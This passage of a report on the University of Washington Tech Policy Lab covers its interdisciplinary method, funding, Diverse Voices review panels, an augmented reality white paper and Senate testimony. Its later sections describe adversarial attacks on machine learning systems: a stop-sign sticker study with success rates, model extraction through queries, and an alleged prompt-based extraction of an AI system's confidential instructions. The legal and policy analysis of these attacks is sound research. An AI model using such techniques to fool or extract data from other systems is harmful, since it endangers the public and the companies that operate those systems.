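# The University of Washington Tech Policy Lab: how it combines law, information science and computer science to advise policymakers

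## The Lab, its three disciplines and its method

The Tech Policy Lab (the Lab) is a research unit at the University of Washington in Seattle that studies new technologies and advises policymakers on them. Three professors, from law, information science and computer science, founded it in 2013. Its subjects have included augmented reality, driverless cars, internet-connected toys, DNA sequencing and artificial intelligence, and its audience ranges from city managers to the United States Senate. The founders believe that making good rules for a new technology requires knowledge from more than one of their fields. "Tech policy" here covers laws as well as the official principles, purchasing rules and company practices that govern how people build and use a technology.

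### Founding and structure

The Tech Policy Lab's three founders each described the problem it was meant to address in its launch release (Tech Policy Lab, 2013). Ryan Calo, a law professor who works on privacy and robotics, said that policymakers can lack the technical knowledge to deal with networks, devices and software. Batya Friedman of the Information School described a "policy vacuum" that opens when technology moves ahead and policymakers have to catch up. Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer security researcher, blamed the division of work among scholars, in which computer scientists look only at technology, legal scholars only at policy and social scientists only at social issues. The Lab's stated mission, to "bridge the gap between technologists and policymakers", follows from these complaints.

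Each of the three schools supplies one co-director. In the Tech Policy Lab's *Looking Back, Moving Forward* (2019), a report on its first years, the directors call their leadership "co-equal". The roles may have been less equal at first, since Microsoft (2013), announcing a gift to the Lab, named Calo as first director and Friedman and Kohno as associate directors who would rotate through the post. The same three people ran the Lab for a decade. Aylin Caliskan, who studies bias in machine learning, replaced Friedman as the Information School's co-director in 2024, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *Welcome Aylin Caliskan as new TPL co-director* (2024). Kohno left the University of Washington for Georgetown University in 2025 but remains a co-director, according to Kohno's web page.

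The Lab stays small on purpose. Ten faculty members and 17 students took part in the year of the 2019 report, some of them from linguistics, electrical engineering and urban planning. The co-directors set the agenda and work on the projects themselves. Friedman contrasted this with research centres that measure success by headcount and budget, and whose leaders become administrators.

### Who pays

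Microsoft announced that it was giving $1.7 million to start the Tech Policy Lab and described the gift as part of a long-term commitment to academic research on technology policy. Later supporters include the City of Seattle, the National Science Foundation, the Hewlett, Knight and MacArthur foundations and the chip maker Qualcomm. The Lab's website lists its funders but not the amounts they gave, so outsiders cannot work out from the list what share of the budget comes from companies.

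Critics of company-funded scholarship argue that donors can influence research without giving instructions. A professor who hopes for another gift may choose a subject that suits the donor, soften a finding, or come to see the problem as the donor's staff see it. This concern applies directly to a lab that advises on rules for technology companies. Microsoft sells products that such rules would cover, including the HoloLens headset, which the Lab used as an example in its 2015 study of augmented reality. It is unclear whether any critic has raised this objection against the Lab by name.

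Since its launch, the Lab's policy has been that private donors may give only unrestricted gifts, with no contract and "no promised products, results, or deliverables of any kind", and that it chooses research topics solely by faculty interest. This rules out a donor ordering a conclusion. It does less to stop the hope of another gift from influencing research, and it does not cover every tie between the Lab's people and their funders. The Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) mentions a 2020 workshop on privacy that the Lab organised with Microsoft, and a co-director whose team won a call for proposals from Facebook. Siegel Family Endowment, which funds the Lab, also made the Lab's executive director, Alex Bolton, a research fellow in 2026. The Tech Policy Lab's *Executive Director named Siegel Fellow* (2026) quotes the funder as saying that the fellowship supports work on questions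 "underpinning our grantmaking".

Lab members do criticise technology companies in public. News items from the Tech Policy Lab (2026) include a co-director's warning about Meta's AI agent and Calo's warning about Amazon's home robots. But neither company is on the Lab's list of funders, so these warnings are weak evidence of how members would treat a company that funds the Lab.

### The four elements

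The Lab set out the four elements of its method in *Augmented Reality* (2015), a short white paper for policymakers on devices that overlay digital information on a person's surroundings.

The Lab begins by working with computer science professors and students to define the technology "as precisely as possible". Computer scientists can tell which features are essential to a technology and which are one company's design choice. Lawmakers who cannot tell the two apart write bad definitions, and Calo gives an example from Nevada in *Ryan Calo Wants to Change the Relationship Between Law and Technology* (Hendrix, 2025). Around 2010 Google brought the state a driverless car, and Nevada passed a law modelled on it, which applied whenever a computer did what a driver would ordinarily do. That suited Google, whose car did all the driving. Makers of luxury cars then found that adaptive cruise control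 and self-parking seemed to fall under the law too, so their cars would need a special licence plate and a $10 million bond. Within a year Nevada had to repeal the law and start over. The state had taken its technical advice from Google, and nobody had asked what other automated cars might look like.

The second element is to work out how the technology affects different people, including some who never chose it, such as a passer-by in view of someone else's camera. The Lab assigns this to the humanities and social sciences, and in practice mostly to information science, which studies how people find, use and share information. Friedman pioneered an approach to this kind of work called value sensitive design, which "engages human values at every stage" of designing a technology, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *10 Years of Impact* (2025). The Lab applies the same thinking to drafting policy.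 Without it, an engineer and a lawyer could easily agree on a rule that fits only one standard user. The Lab's researchers could make the same mistake, so they also show drafts to panels of people from outside the technology mainstream, a procedure called Diverse Voices.

Calo considers forecasting these effects the hardest part of any such analysis because of the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows what it will do, which is a reason to wait before regulating it. By the time its effects are clear, regulation is harder because people depend on the technology and its makers have lobbyists.

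For the third element, legal researchers look for assumptions held by judges and policymakers that "no longer make sense in light of the new technology". Much American privacy law, for instance, depends on how much privacy a person can reasonably expect, and cameras that never switch off may change what people expect. A computer scientist could build such a camera, and an information scientist could interview everyone around it, without either noticing that a legal test had shifted. The lawyers, in turn, need the others to tell them what is new before they can say which assumption has failed.

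The last element is a set of conditional recommendations, which take the form "if you value this, then consider that". The white paper's recommendations "do not purport to advance any particular vision", and the Lab means them to be usable whatever values a policymaker holds. The reason for this approach is that design choices often trade one good against another. A headset open to outside developers may bring its owners more freedom and more innovation, but also more malicious apps. A legislator who cares most about innovation and one who cares most about consumer safety can both use that finding and reasonably write different rules. Research can show that the trade-off exists but not which good should take priority, and professors have no mandate to decide that for everyone else.

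The Lab's advice was not always conditional. Of the five recommendations in the Tech Policy Lab paper, only the one about trade-offs reads as conditional. The other four, which include working out how an attacker might defeat a system and consulting diverse groups, are procedural advice for everybody. The Lab's aim of "wiser, more inclusive tech policy" also commits it to inclusion as a value, even when a policymaker does not share it.

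### Calo's later version

Ten years later, Calo published a more elaborate method for legal scholars in *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* (2025). The book presents one director's view, not the Lab's, but its method clearly resembles the Lab's. Wu (2026), in *Book review*, lists its four steps as definition, envisioning, analysis and intervention. According to Lavrenteva (2025), in *Book Review*, Calo applies them to cochlear implants, augmented reality and adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make machine learning systems err or reveal their training data. The Lab has worked on the last two.

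The first two steps closely follow the Lab's first two elements. An author decides how general to be, identifies what defines the technology and sets it apart from others, and then asks whose lives it changes. Here Calo borrows from value sensitive design and the theory of affordances, meaning the actions an object makes possible for a person.

The two methods differ at the third step. In 2015 the Lab left values to the policymaker, whereas Calo now wants the analyst to declare a "normative baseline", the standard by which the analyst judges the technology's effects. The baseline might be a return to how things stood before the technology arrived, progress towards an existing goal such as efficiency, or a new state of affairs that the analyst argues for. In the fourth step the analyst chooses an intervention and defends it. Calo's method is still close to the Lab's, because the recommendation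 is conditional on a baseline that the analyst has chosen and declared, so a reader who rejects the baseline knows to discount the advice.

A bigger difference is that the Lab's method needs a team, while Calo's steps suit a single scholar, or a congressional aide whose senator wants to know what to do about deepfakes. Calo told UW News that such aides now call experts, read newspaper articles and talk to industry, but not methodically. Aides who follow the book will ask better questions, but they will still have no computer scientist among their colleagues to answer them.

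Reviewers have welcomed the book but found gaps in it. Wu objects that the last step compares government regulation only with no regulation, although online communities often make the first rules. Reddit moderators, for example, were among the earliest to regulate AI-generated posts. Wu also sketches two rival methods. One infers from existing laws what lawmakers think the technology is. The other considers several definitions and asks what legal result each would produce, which might have prevented Nevada's first law. Lavrenteva finds that the framework relies heavily on affordances and would like it to incorporate feminist theory and political economy more fully. Daniel Gervais, in the online review journal Jotwell, admires the book's care with definitions but thinks readers might want more on power and inequality. The Lab's outside panels partly address that last complaint, but Wu's account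 of the four steps includes nothing like them. All three reviewers assess the book as scholarship, and none tests whether following its steps leads to better laws.

### From research to better policy

A "theory of change" is an account of how an organisation's work should lead to the results it wants. The term is not the Lab's own, and this account is a reconstruction from its statements. A mixed team studies a technology that is new, likely to affect many people and short of researchers. The team turns its findings into a document that non-specialists can read. The document or its authors reach policymakers through testimony, meetings or training, and the policymakers then write better policy than they otherwise would have.

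Outsiders can check some of these links more easily than others. The research and the documents are public. According to the 2019 Tech Policy Lab report, they came to more than 20 academic papers, 14 videos, four toolkits and guides, and two white papers. White papers, the documents the chain most depends on, were therefore the rarest. Formal contact with policymakers can be checked through official records, such as those of Senate hearings. Calo has testified before the Senate four times and, by the Lab's account, drew on Lab materials twice. Informal contact is harder to check. The Tech Policy Lab's *2018 Annual Report* (2018) mentions a meeting on artificial intelligence between Senator Maria Cantwell and university experts, but not what the senator took away from it.

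The last link is the hardest to prove. Anyone can compare a draft with the final text to see what changed, but crediting the Lab with the change requires evidence that officials acted on its advice and not on somebody else's. Even that evidence wouldn't show whether the policy was any better. That would require knowing what the rule did once it was in force, and in its reports the Lab mostly counts adoptions, hearings and press coverage.

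The Lab also works through its students. The 2018 report lists training technologists who understand policy and policymakers who understand technology as a core goal. Students join the research teams and debate current cases in a weekly discussion group, and by 2019 more than 500 had taken the Lab's teaching modules. Katherine Pratt, profiled in the Lab's ten-year report, wrote a dissertation on attacks against brain-computer interfaces, with Calo and Kohno on the committee. Calo then introduced Pratt to the founder of TechCongress, which led to six months in Congress as a technology policy staffer.

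Careers like this are easy to verify, but the Lab's part in them is harder to establish, because students who already care about policy are the most likely to join and the employers on the report's alumni list range from the Federal Trade Commission to Starbucks. Pratt now tests AI models for security flaws at Microsoft, where two of the three former students profiled in the report work. That may mean that people trained in policy are shaping the company's products, that Microsoft, a donor, has found a good place to recruit, or both.

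## Augmented reality: the method applied, and tested by outside panels

The Lab's 2015 white paper on augmented reality is the clearest example of its method, because it works through the four elements in order. It was the Lab's first official white paper for a policy audience, according to the UW Information School's *Life, enhanced*. Nine people from law, computer science and information science contributed to it.

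### From definition to recommendations

The Tech Policy Lab defined augmented reality by six features. The system senses its surroundings, for example with a camera or GPS. It processes at least some of that data in real time. It gives the user information, generally as an overlay on what the user perceives. That information relates to what the user is doing at that moment. The system recognises and tracks real objects or people. It is also mobile or wearable. Glasses that recognise an approaching acquaintance and display the person's name have all six features. Virtual reality lacks the third because it replaces the user's surroundings instead of adding information to them.

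The Lab claims only that most augmented reality systems have most of these features. This looser definition avoids Nevada's mistake of modelling a definition on one company's product, but it is hard to use in a statute because the Lab does not specify how many features are enough. Pokémon Go, the 2016 phone game that introduced many people to augmented reality, placed cartoon creatures over the camera's view of a street without recognising much of what was there. A legislator who wanted a law to cover the game, but not every phone with a map app, would still have to decide which features were essential.

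The definition leaves designers many choices. They decide whether outsiders can write apps for a device, whether it keeps its recordings, whether it analyses them itself or sends them to a company's server, and whether bystanders are notified. These choices affect people differently. A user who forgets faces can get a reminder, and one who knows nothing about cars can follow instructions for changing a fan belt, while a bystander may only end up being recorded. The technology can also both help and harm the same group. It could give young people in prison practical training without an expensive workshop, and later let any landlord or employer who looked at them see their arrest records.

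The Lab sorts the resulting legal problems into collection (what a device takes in) and display (what it shows). One collection problem is the third-party doctrine, under which Americans have a weaker claim to privacy in information they willingly give to someone else, such as a bank. A headset that relies on a remote server could send a company a record of nearly everything its wearer does. The Lab expected this either to give the government easier access to people's daily lives or to put more pressure on the doctrine. The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in 2018 in *Carpenter v. United States*, a case about mobile phone location records.

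Product liability is an example of a display problem. A manufacturer may have to pay for injuries that a defective product causes, but American courts do not generally treat information as a product, so the publisher of a guide to edible mushrooms is not liable to a reader who is poisoned after relying on it. Suppose a headset labels the mushroom in front of the wearer as edible. The label is still information, but it appears as part of the scene, and the wearer may act on it at once. The Lab thought such cases could lead to a new category of liability, somewhere between information and objects.

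The paper ends with five recommendations. Policymakers should avoid rules that assume the technology won't change, work out who might attack a system and how (threat modelling), coordinate with designers, consult diverse groups, and acknowledge that design choices involve trade-offs. Calo later called them "very broad in nature", in testimony printed in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Exploring Augmented Reality* (2017). A legislator could follow them when planning a hearing, for instance by inviting a security researcher and a blind user as well as manufacturers. But none offers wording for a law, names an agency or settles who should pay in the mushroom case, and the Lab addressed the one about diverse groups to academia and industry. The legal analysis is more useful to a legislator because it identifies doctrines for a committee's lawyers to examine.

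### How Diverse Voices works

The white paper was also the first test of Diverse Voices, the Lab's procedure for showing a draft to outside panels. The procedure's developers wanted to prevent mistakes like one in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. That law bans breaking the digital locks on media and devices, and the ban also stopped blind people from converting digital media into a form they could use. Advocates have to ask for an exemption every three years. A blind reader of the draft law might have spotted the problem.

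The developers call such a reader an "experiential expert". The term covers people who live in the situation a policy affects and those close to them, such as relatives or the staff of support organisations. The developers treat what these people know as a third kind of expertise, alongside technical and legal expertise.

The procedure starts with a nearly finished draft and an author willing to change it. Two facilitators choose at least three groups, giving priority to people whom the technology could affect most and who have few other ways to comment. For each group they recruit three to six panellists, at least one of whom has lived the group's experience, and send them the draft two weeks ahead. Each panel meets separately for 90 minutes. The facilitators show video clips or cartoons of the technology and ask for first impressions. They then spend about an hour on the draft, asking what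 is wrong or missing and how its wording could mislead policymakers. Afterwards they sort the transcript into themes and write the author a memo that ties each criticism to a page of the draft. If the author revises the document, the panellists see the new version.

The method comes from a cheap form of usability testing in which a few evaluators quickly find many, but not all, of a design's faults. The Tech Policy Lab's *Diverse Voices* (2017), which announced a how-to guide funded by the Hewlett Foundation and Microsoft, describes the method as low-cost for authors and panellists. That is fair, since the author only has to supply a draft and read the memos, and a panellist spends about six hours. Facilitators do most of the work. Each needs about 40 hours per panel, and three panels take roughly 240 hours of staff time. Recruitment can be slow, and for the augmented reality paper it took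 20 hours for the panel on disability and 50 for the panel on imprisonment. The Lab did not pay those panellists, but it paid the next set $150 each.

### What the panels changed

Three panels read the augmented reality draft, one for people with disabilities, one for current and former prisoners, and one for women. The disability panel included a blind developer of assistive technology and a researcher whose parents were both deaf. Its members objected to the draft's definition of augmented reality as adding a layer to what the user perceives. That definition doesn't fit a headset that guides a blind person around a room by sound, because the headset replaces sight rather than adding to it.

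This difference could affect the law. A legislator who thinks of augmented reality as a luxury may see little harm in banning it wherever it threatens privacy. One panellist imagined a device that had to shut off automatically in a public toilet, which would leave a person with low vision unable to navigate. Defining augmented reality to include replacing a sense would also make it easier to argue that the devices are assistive technology, protected under laws such as the Americans with Disabilities Act.

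Calo told the developers that the team had changed the definition because of this panel, but the published text only partly supports that. The first key finding in the Tech Policy Lab paper refers to "supplementing or replacing human senses", and a later passage warns that a sudden interruption could be dangerous for a disabled user. But the third of the six features is still "output (overlay) information", followed by the sentence the panel had criticised, about information "overlaid on the user's usual perception". That feature allows for sound and vibration as well as images, but not for replacing a sense. An aide who copied the six features into a bill would include the wording the panel objected to.

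The panel on imprisonment worried that police could use headsets to run background checks on everyone in view. It also suggested using the technology for education in prison, which Calo said replaced a weaker example about training college quarterbacks. The women's panel surprised the facilitators, who had expected its members to worry about being watched. Panellists thought instead that hands-free directions would help women feel confident in unfamiliar places, and that recordings could document abuse. The published paper includes these benefits alongside the privacy risks. The women's panel also wanted rules to stop police and lawyers from discrediting such recordings, but the Lab made no recommendation about that.

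No panel foresaw a racial risk that became obvious when Pokémon Go came out the following summer. Many young men of colour were uncomfortable with a game that sent them to unfamiliar places, possibly at night, to point a phone around. Calo acknowledged that the team had missed this and suggested running a panel on race every time. The white paper had mentioned racial profiling, but as something that information on a display might encourage users to do to other people, whereas Pokémon Go put the users themselves at risk. Even after the game's release, the Tech Policy Lab's *PokemonGO and Policy for Augmented Reality Applications* (2016) mentioned possible nuisance claims but not race. A panel on race might have caught the problem in 2015, though its members would have had to imagine a game that did not yet exist.

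### Two later uses

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, was the second author to try Diverse Voices, using it for a paper on how governments can promote automated driving. Panels of young people, non-drivers and people with extremely low incomes reviewed the paper. Smith's proposals included higher fuel taxes, smaller parking subsidies, higher insurance minimums and stricter enforcement of emissions rules for older cars. The low-income panel found these punitive. One panellist said that it was impossible to take two small children grocery shopping by bus, and that under such rules the family would drive an unregistered, uninsured car.

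Smith left the paper unchanged. The draft already acknowledged that the policies could hurt some poor people in the near term, and Smith agreed that this was a real problem, but maintained that driving is too cheap because its price leaves out harms such as the danger to other people. Panellists who did not drive had asked why governments should promote automated cars at all, and Smith replied that the paper explicitly did not address that question. An author can understand a criticism and still have good reasons to reject it, so leaving the paper unchanged was not simply a failure. But the panellists never heard Smith's reasons, because the facilitators had no new version to show them and did not contact them about the paper again.

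The third document was a set of principles on how courts in Washington State acquire and use technology. According to the Public Sphere Project, the state's Supreme Court became the first American court to adopt such principles by formal order in 2004, after a process involving about 200 people and organisations. A state committee later asked the Lab to help revise them, and the Lab ran panels for legal professionals, current and former prisoners, immigrants and rural communities.

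The blog post *Rural Legal Scholarship* (Legal Ruralism, 2024) quotes at length from an article on the project by Friedman and Lassana Magassa, who had organised the panels for the white paper. Members of the rural panel thought that the principles paid too much attention to "high-tech" and too little to "high-touch", meaning the people who do the courts' work and listen to those who use the courts. They also worried that poor translation could misrepresent people. They asked for training in when to use technology, after one lawyer described a judge who had forbidden an assistant to do research on a phone but did not mind a laptop.

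The revised document had two new principles, on human touch and language access, and the state Supreme Court adopted it. The Tech Policy Lab's *Article highlights success of ‘Diverse Voices’ impacting court system* (2024) presents this as a success, and it is the best evidence for the method, since a public body changed an official text. However, the evidence that the panels caused the change comes from the people who ran them. The state's chief justice praised partners for working "with the Technology Principles in focus" in *Re-Imagining Our Courts*, the Court Recovery Task Force's report on the response to COVID-19. This suggests court officials use the principles, but not that the two additions have altered any decision.

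The developers attribute the difference in uptake (changes resulting from the advice) to the attitude of the committee, which had asked for help and was open to revision. Smith also took part willingly and praised the process, so this cannot be the whole explanation. What the panels asked for may matter more. The committee and the Lab could satisfy their panels largely by adding material such as a principle, a broader definition or a better example, whereas Smith would have had to withdraw policies that the paper was written to recommend. Calo also helped to run the organisation that invented the procedure, and so had a reason to make it work. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations, but if the panels' requests made the difference, Diverse Voices is better at filling gaps in a document than at changing its main position. The developers have suggested requiring authors to revise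 or explain why they did not, which would at least have given Smith's panellists an answer.

### Limits and outside assessment

The developers acknowledge the method's limits. A panel of three to six people cannot represent a whole group. The facilitators choose the groups and the clips, and decide which comments go into the memo. A single session without direct contact with the author may miss some concerns or fail to convey how strongly people feel. The format also does not suit young children, people who read very little or people with dementia.

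The rural court panel shows how much recruitment matters. According to Legal Ruralism, its members were a family lawyer, the city attorney of a small town, and a legal assistant who worked as a parenting coach. They knew rural courts well as professionals, but none seems to have joined as someone with their own case. Finding even these three took 30 hours, compared with 10 for the panel of legal professionals.

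A bigger weakness is that the people who designed the method also assessed it. Friedman and Magassa contributed to the white paper and then helped evaluate how the panels had improved it, relying largely on what Calo, a director of the Lab, told them. They did not compare the panels with ordinary peer review or a public comment period, or study how panellists felt about the process. The evidence supports the modest claim that panels raise points authors have overlooked, and that authors sometimes use them. It is unclear whether 240 hours of another kind of consultation would do better.

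No independent evaluation of Diverse Voices seems to have appeared by late 2026. Everyday Ethics' *Diverse Voices*, an entry in a catalogue of design methods, lists the steps without testing them, and Legal Ruralism recommends the article on the courts without criticising the method. Critics of public consultation in general have argued that organisers control who takes part, and that people's contributions matter less when they are asked late. The second criticism fits Diverse Voices closely, because the method deliberately consults panels only once a draft is nearly finished. By then the author has already settled the question the non-drivers wanted to discuss.

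### The Senate hearing

In November 2016 Calo testified at a Senate hearing on augmented reality. The other four witnesses were a market analyst, a lawyer for the video game industry, and the chief executives of Niantic, which made Pokémon Go, and DAQRI, which made an augmented reality helmet. Calo submitted the white paper with a short written statement and spent much of the opening testimony on the paper's five recommendations. The statement defined augmented reality as supplementing "or in some cases, replacing" human senses, which put the disability panel's point on the official record.

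Senator Cory Booker said he had read the paper, and then said he hoped fear of the worst case would not lead Congress to over-regulate. This does not show that the paper changed his mind, since he had long complained that regulation was choking innovation. The R Street Institute (2018) and the Mercatus Center, two think tanks that generally favour light regulation, cited the paper in footnotes. Senator Bill Nelson asked in a prepared statement whether hackers could hide a stop sign from a driver. The paper has a similar example, an advertisement that covers a stop sign, but Nelson did not mention the paper and may have thought of the danger independently.

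Nelson also asked whether a hacker could make a pilot see a flock of birds that was not there. Calo cited the paper's advice on threat modelling and told a story about Kohno. While out running, Kohno had seen a spider in an exterminator's advertisement on a phone, thrown the phone to the ground and broken it. The white paper uses a picture of a virtual spider to illustrate the same danger, "digital assault".

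Calo's most specific advice came in written answers to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, not in the white paper. Calo said without conditions that "regulating AR at this early stage would be unwise", which was close to what the industry witnesses wanted. Calo also raised the possibility of protecting headset makers from some lawsuits if they open their devices to outside developers, an idea from an earlier article by Calo on robotics. The white paper's broad recommendations were not enough for senators who wanted to know what to do, so Calo drew on personal views and other research.

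Calo also asked the government to make it "absolutely crystal clear" that researchers may examine devices for security flaws. He explained that researchers worried this could violate the Digital Millennium Copyright Act or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. The Lab had a direct interest in the issue, since Kohno had done early research showing that an attacker could take control of a car.

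## Altered stop signs and scraped personal data: technical studies joined to legal analysis

The augmented reality paper drew on existing knowledge of the technology. In each of two later projects, people connected with the Lab ran a technical study and asked what the results meant for the law. One study tested whether stickers could make a computer misread a stop sign, and the other searched a large AI training set for personal data.

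### The stop sign experiment

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Computer scientists found in 2013 that changing a few pixels could make a classifier mislabel a picture. Causing the same error by altering a real object is harder, because a camera in a moving car sees a road sign from many distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed that it was possible in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Kohno was one of the nine authors, who came from several institutions, and the Lab was one of many funders.

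The team built two classifiers, one trained on American road signs and one on German signs with American stop signs swapped in. It altered stop signs with a full-size printed poster or with black and white stickers that resembled graffiti or abstract art. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier mistook the stop sign for the speed limit sign the researchers had chosen.

For the stationary tests, the researchers photographed signs from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. For the drive-by tests, they mounted a phone on a car, began filming about 250 feet from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles per hour. They then ran the classifier on every tenth frame. Both classifiers read unaltered stop signs almost perfectly.

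| Classifier | Alteration | Success, stationary | Success, drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Poster | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | No result given |
| American signs | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti stickers failed only within 10 feet of the sign, by which point a car should already have braked. But some of the successes were narrow. From one position, the American classifier scored "speed limit" at 37% and "stop" at 31%.

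The results are weak evidence of how a real car would have behaved. The researchers had full access to the inner workings of both classifiers, which an attacker might not have, and they cropped each picture to the sign by hand. With rougher cropping, the abstract stickers produced the answer the researchers wanted 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one, although the classifiers still gave a wrong answer of some kind at least 90% of the time.

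A car must also use a program called a detector to find the sign in a street scene before reading it. Another team replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), using data that the stop sign researchers had shared. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their attack did fool a detector. The experiment is now of historical interest as a record of what was possible against small classifiers in 2017.

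### Is tricking a computer hacking?

Kohno, Ivan Evtimov and Earlence Fernandes, who had all worked on the experiment, then studied its legal implications with Calo and David O'Hair of the law school. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) asked in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* whether laws against breaking into computers also cover adversarial machine learning. The essay, a conference draft, lists all five authors under the Lab's name. It describes three kinds of attack: fooling a trained model, corrupting the data it learns from, and extracting private data from it.

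Their main example was the CFAA. Its access provision applies to anyone who uses a "protected computer" without authorization, or "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information. Its damage provision applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. "Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. Courts have read "protected computer" to include mobile phones, and would probably include a driverless car.

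There must also be a consequence, such as an injury, a threat to public safety or $5,000 in losses, unless the target is a government computer used for justice, defence or national security. Penalties reach 20 years in prison, and victims can sue.

Calo and colleagues imagine the founder of a driverless car company who learns to alter a stop sign so that cars speed up. The founder alters signs near a competitor's plant, and one of the competitor's cars hits another vehicle and injures someone. The argument for liability is that the founder used the sign to transmit "information" to the car's computer and endangered the public. If the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software, the CFAA would almost certainly apply. Courts have also read "transmission" broadly when safety was at stake, and one applied it to radio signals that jammed a police dispatch system.

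The argument against liability is that the founder bypassed no security, because the car's camera is meant to look at signs. It is hard to call stickers a transmission of code, or to say what the founder damaged "without authorization" when the car's computer still runs as built. A court reasoned similarly about a gambler who found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it pay out. It refused to treat this as hacking because the gambler had not circumvented any security.

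The essay's other main example is a shoplifter whose makeup makes a shop's facial recognition system mistake her for somebody else, although people still recognize her. She has also deliberately given a computer misleading input, so an argument that applies to the stop sign seems to apply to her too. She has a right to wear makeup, whereas the founder had no right to alter a road sign, but that difference does not determine whether the CFAA applies. Physical harm does not reliably separate the cases either, because tricking a car will not always hurt anyone. If a court ruled against the founder, a prosecutor might use the ruling against a traveller who wore such makeup only to avoid government cameras at an airport.

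The stop sign example matters less than the essay suggests. The founder would still face punishment if the CFAA did not apply, since state law already punishes people who damage road signs or recklessly injure others. Cases where no older criminal law obviously applies are harder. In another of the essay's examples, an employee with permission to use a drug company's model asks it questions that reveal the patient data behind it.

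### Three feared harms and an admitted tension

Calo and colleagues feared three harms from this uncertainty. Prosecutors might stretch the CFAA to cover conduct that most people find acceptable, such as hiding from cameras. Researchers might stop testing AI systems for safety, privacy and bias because the CFAA has no research exception. Companies might not bother to make their products hard to trick, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against firms with poor security, also treats attacks as break-ins.

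The essay supports the first and third fears mainly by reasoning from the law. For the second, it says others have already shown that the CFAA discourages research, but the draft's footnote for that claim is blank. The essay gives no example of a researcher who abandoned a test of an AI model.

The authors made a recommendation for each fear. They wanted lawmakers to clarify the CFAA so that prosecutors have less discretion, and to exempt research into how well AI systems resist attack. The second request resembles one Calo made to the Senate in 2016. They also wanted incentives for companies to build more resilient systems, perhaps through FTC action against products that are too easy to trick. The authors recommended the same steps to every policymaker, whereas recommendations under the Lab's method are conditional.

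The authors admit that "there may be a tension here", because they want to define hacking narrowly when someone faces prosecution but security broadly when a company sells a product. They propose that the FTC treat poor resistance to known tricks as a separate kind of unfair practice, without deciding that tricking is hacking.

This works in principle because the two rules have different purposes. A criminal law needs clear limits because people can go to prison for breaking it, while a safety duty requires a company to prepare for foreseeable trouble whether or not anyone commits a crime. A shop may have to repair a loose stair even if nobody would go to prison for loosening it. The research exemption would also help the FTC enforce the duty, because the agency can hardly expect companies to guard against tricks that nobody has been free to discover.

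The practical difficulty is deciding how much resistance to require. The authors would act against a system that is "too easy (whatever that comes to mean) to trick", yet they say no defence against adversarial examples had worked so far. A regulator could have asked companies to test their products and add other sensors, but not to prevent every trick.

### Later analysis and the law in 2026

Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, from Microsoft, the Citizen Lab and Harvard, took up the question in *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020). They called earlier work on it "sparse" and noted that Calo and colleagues had covered only three kinds of attack. They also reported that other researchers had used stickers to make Tesla's self-driving system veer off the highway, so by then the danger extended beyond classifiers that researchers had built themselves.

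They wanted to tell researchers about the risks of their work, so they imagined a legitimate user of a paid image recognition service, bound by its terms of use, rather than a saboteur. Fooling the service with altered images probably wouldn't violate either provision of the CFAA, because the user doesn't get past any barrier, and the service keeps working with nothing deleted or corrupted.

Copying the model by sending it many queries was legally riskier. Terms of use often forbid reverse engineering, and federal appeals courts had split four to three on whether violating those terms could count as exceeding authorized access. A researcher in Texas therefore faced more risk than one in California.

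This answer is firmer than the one in the 2018 essay, which called the question close. But it does not settle the stop sign case, because the imagined user endangers nobody and courts have read the CFAA more broadly when public safety was at risk.

Siva Kumar and colleagues predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrower reading of the access provision, and in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) it did. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that people exceed their authorized access only if they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and that a bad motive is not enough. It left open whether a written policy can put information off limits or only a technical barrier. The ruling makes the access provision less threatening to researchers, but the stop sign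 case depends mostly on the damage provision, which the Court did not interpret.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning work to find or fix security flaws in ways designed to avoid harm. This gives researchers part of the protection that Calo and colleagues wanted, but the department can withdraw the policy, and companies can still sue. The policy also refers to security flaws, which may not include bias. In 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt research on bias in generative AI from the Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

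Private lawsuits may be the first to test whether tricking an AI model is hacking. In 2025 the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, under the CFAA and other laws, alleging that Pathway had used deceptive prompts to extract the confidential instructions behind OpenEvidence's system. It is unclear whether any court had decided the question by late 2026.

The European Union has dealt with companies' duties separately, much as the essay suggested the FTC could. Its 2024 AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist adversarial examples and corrupted training data. None of these changes has a known link to the essay.

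### Personal data in a training set

Anti-hacking law also gives little protection against scraping, the automated copying of web pages. A federal appeals court found in 2022 that scraping pages open to everyone probably does not violate the CFAA. People who object to AI developers copying their photographs therefore have to rely on privacy law.

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) combined an audit of scraped data with legal analysis. They studied DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers released it in 2023 as a table of web links, with a tool that downloads the images and blurs faces by default. The makers warned that it very likely contained sensitive data and intended it for academic research, but its licence allows commercial use. People had downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times by the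 time of the audit.

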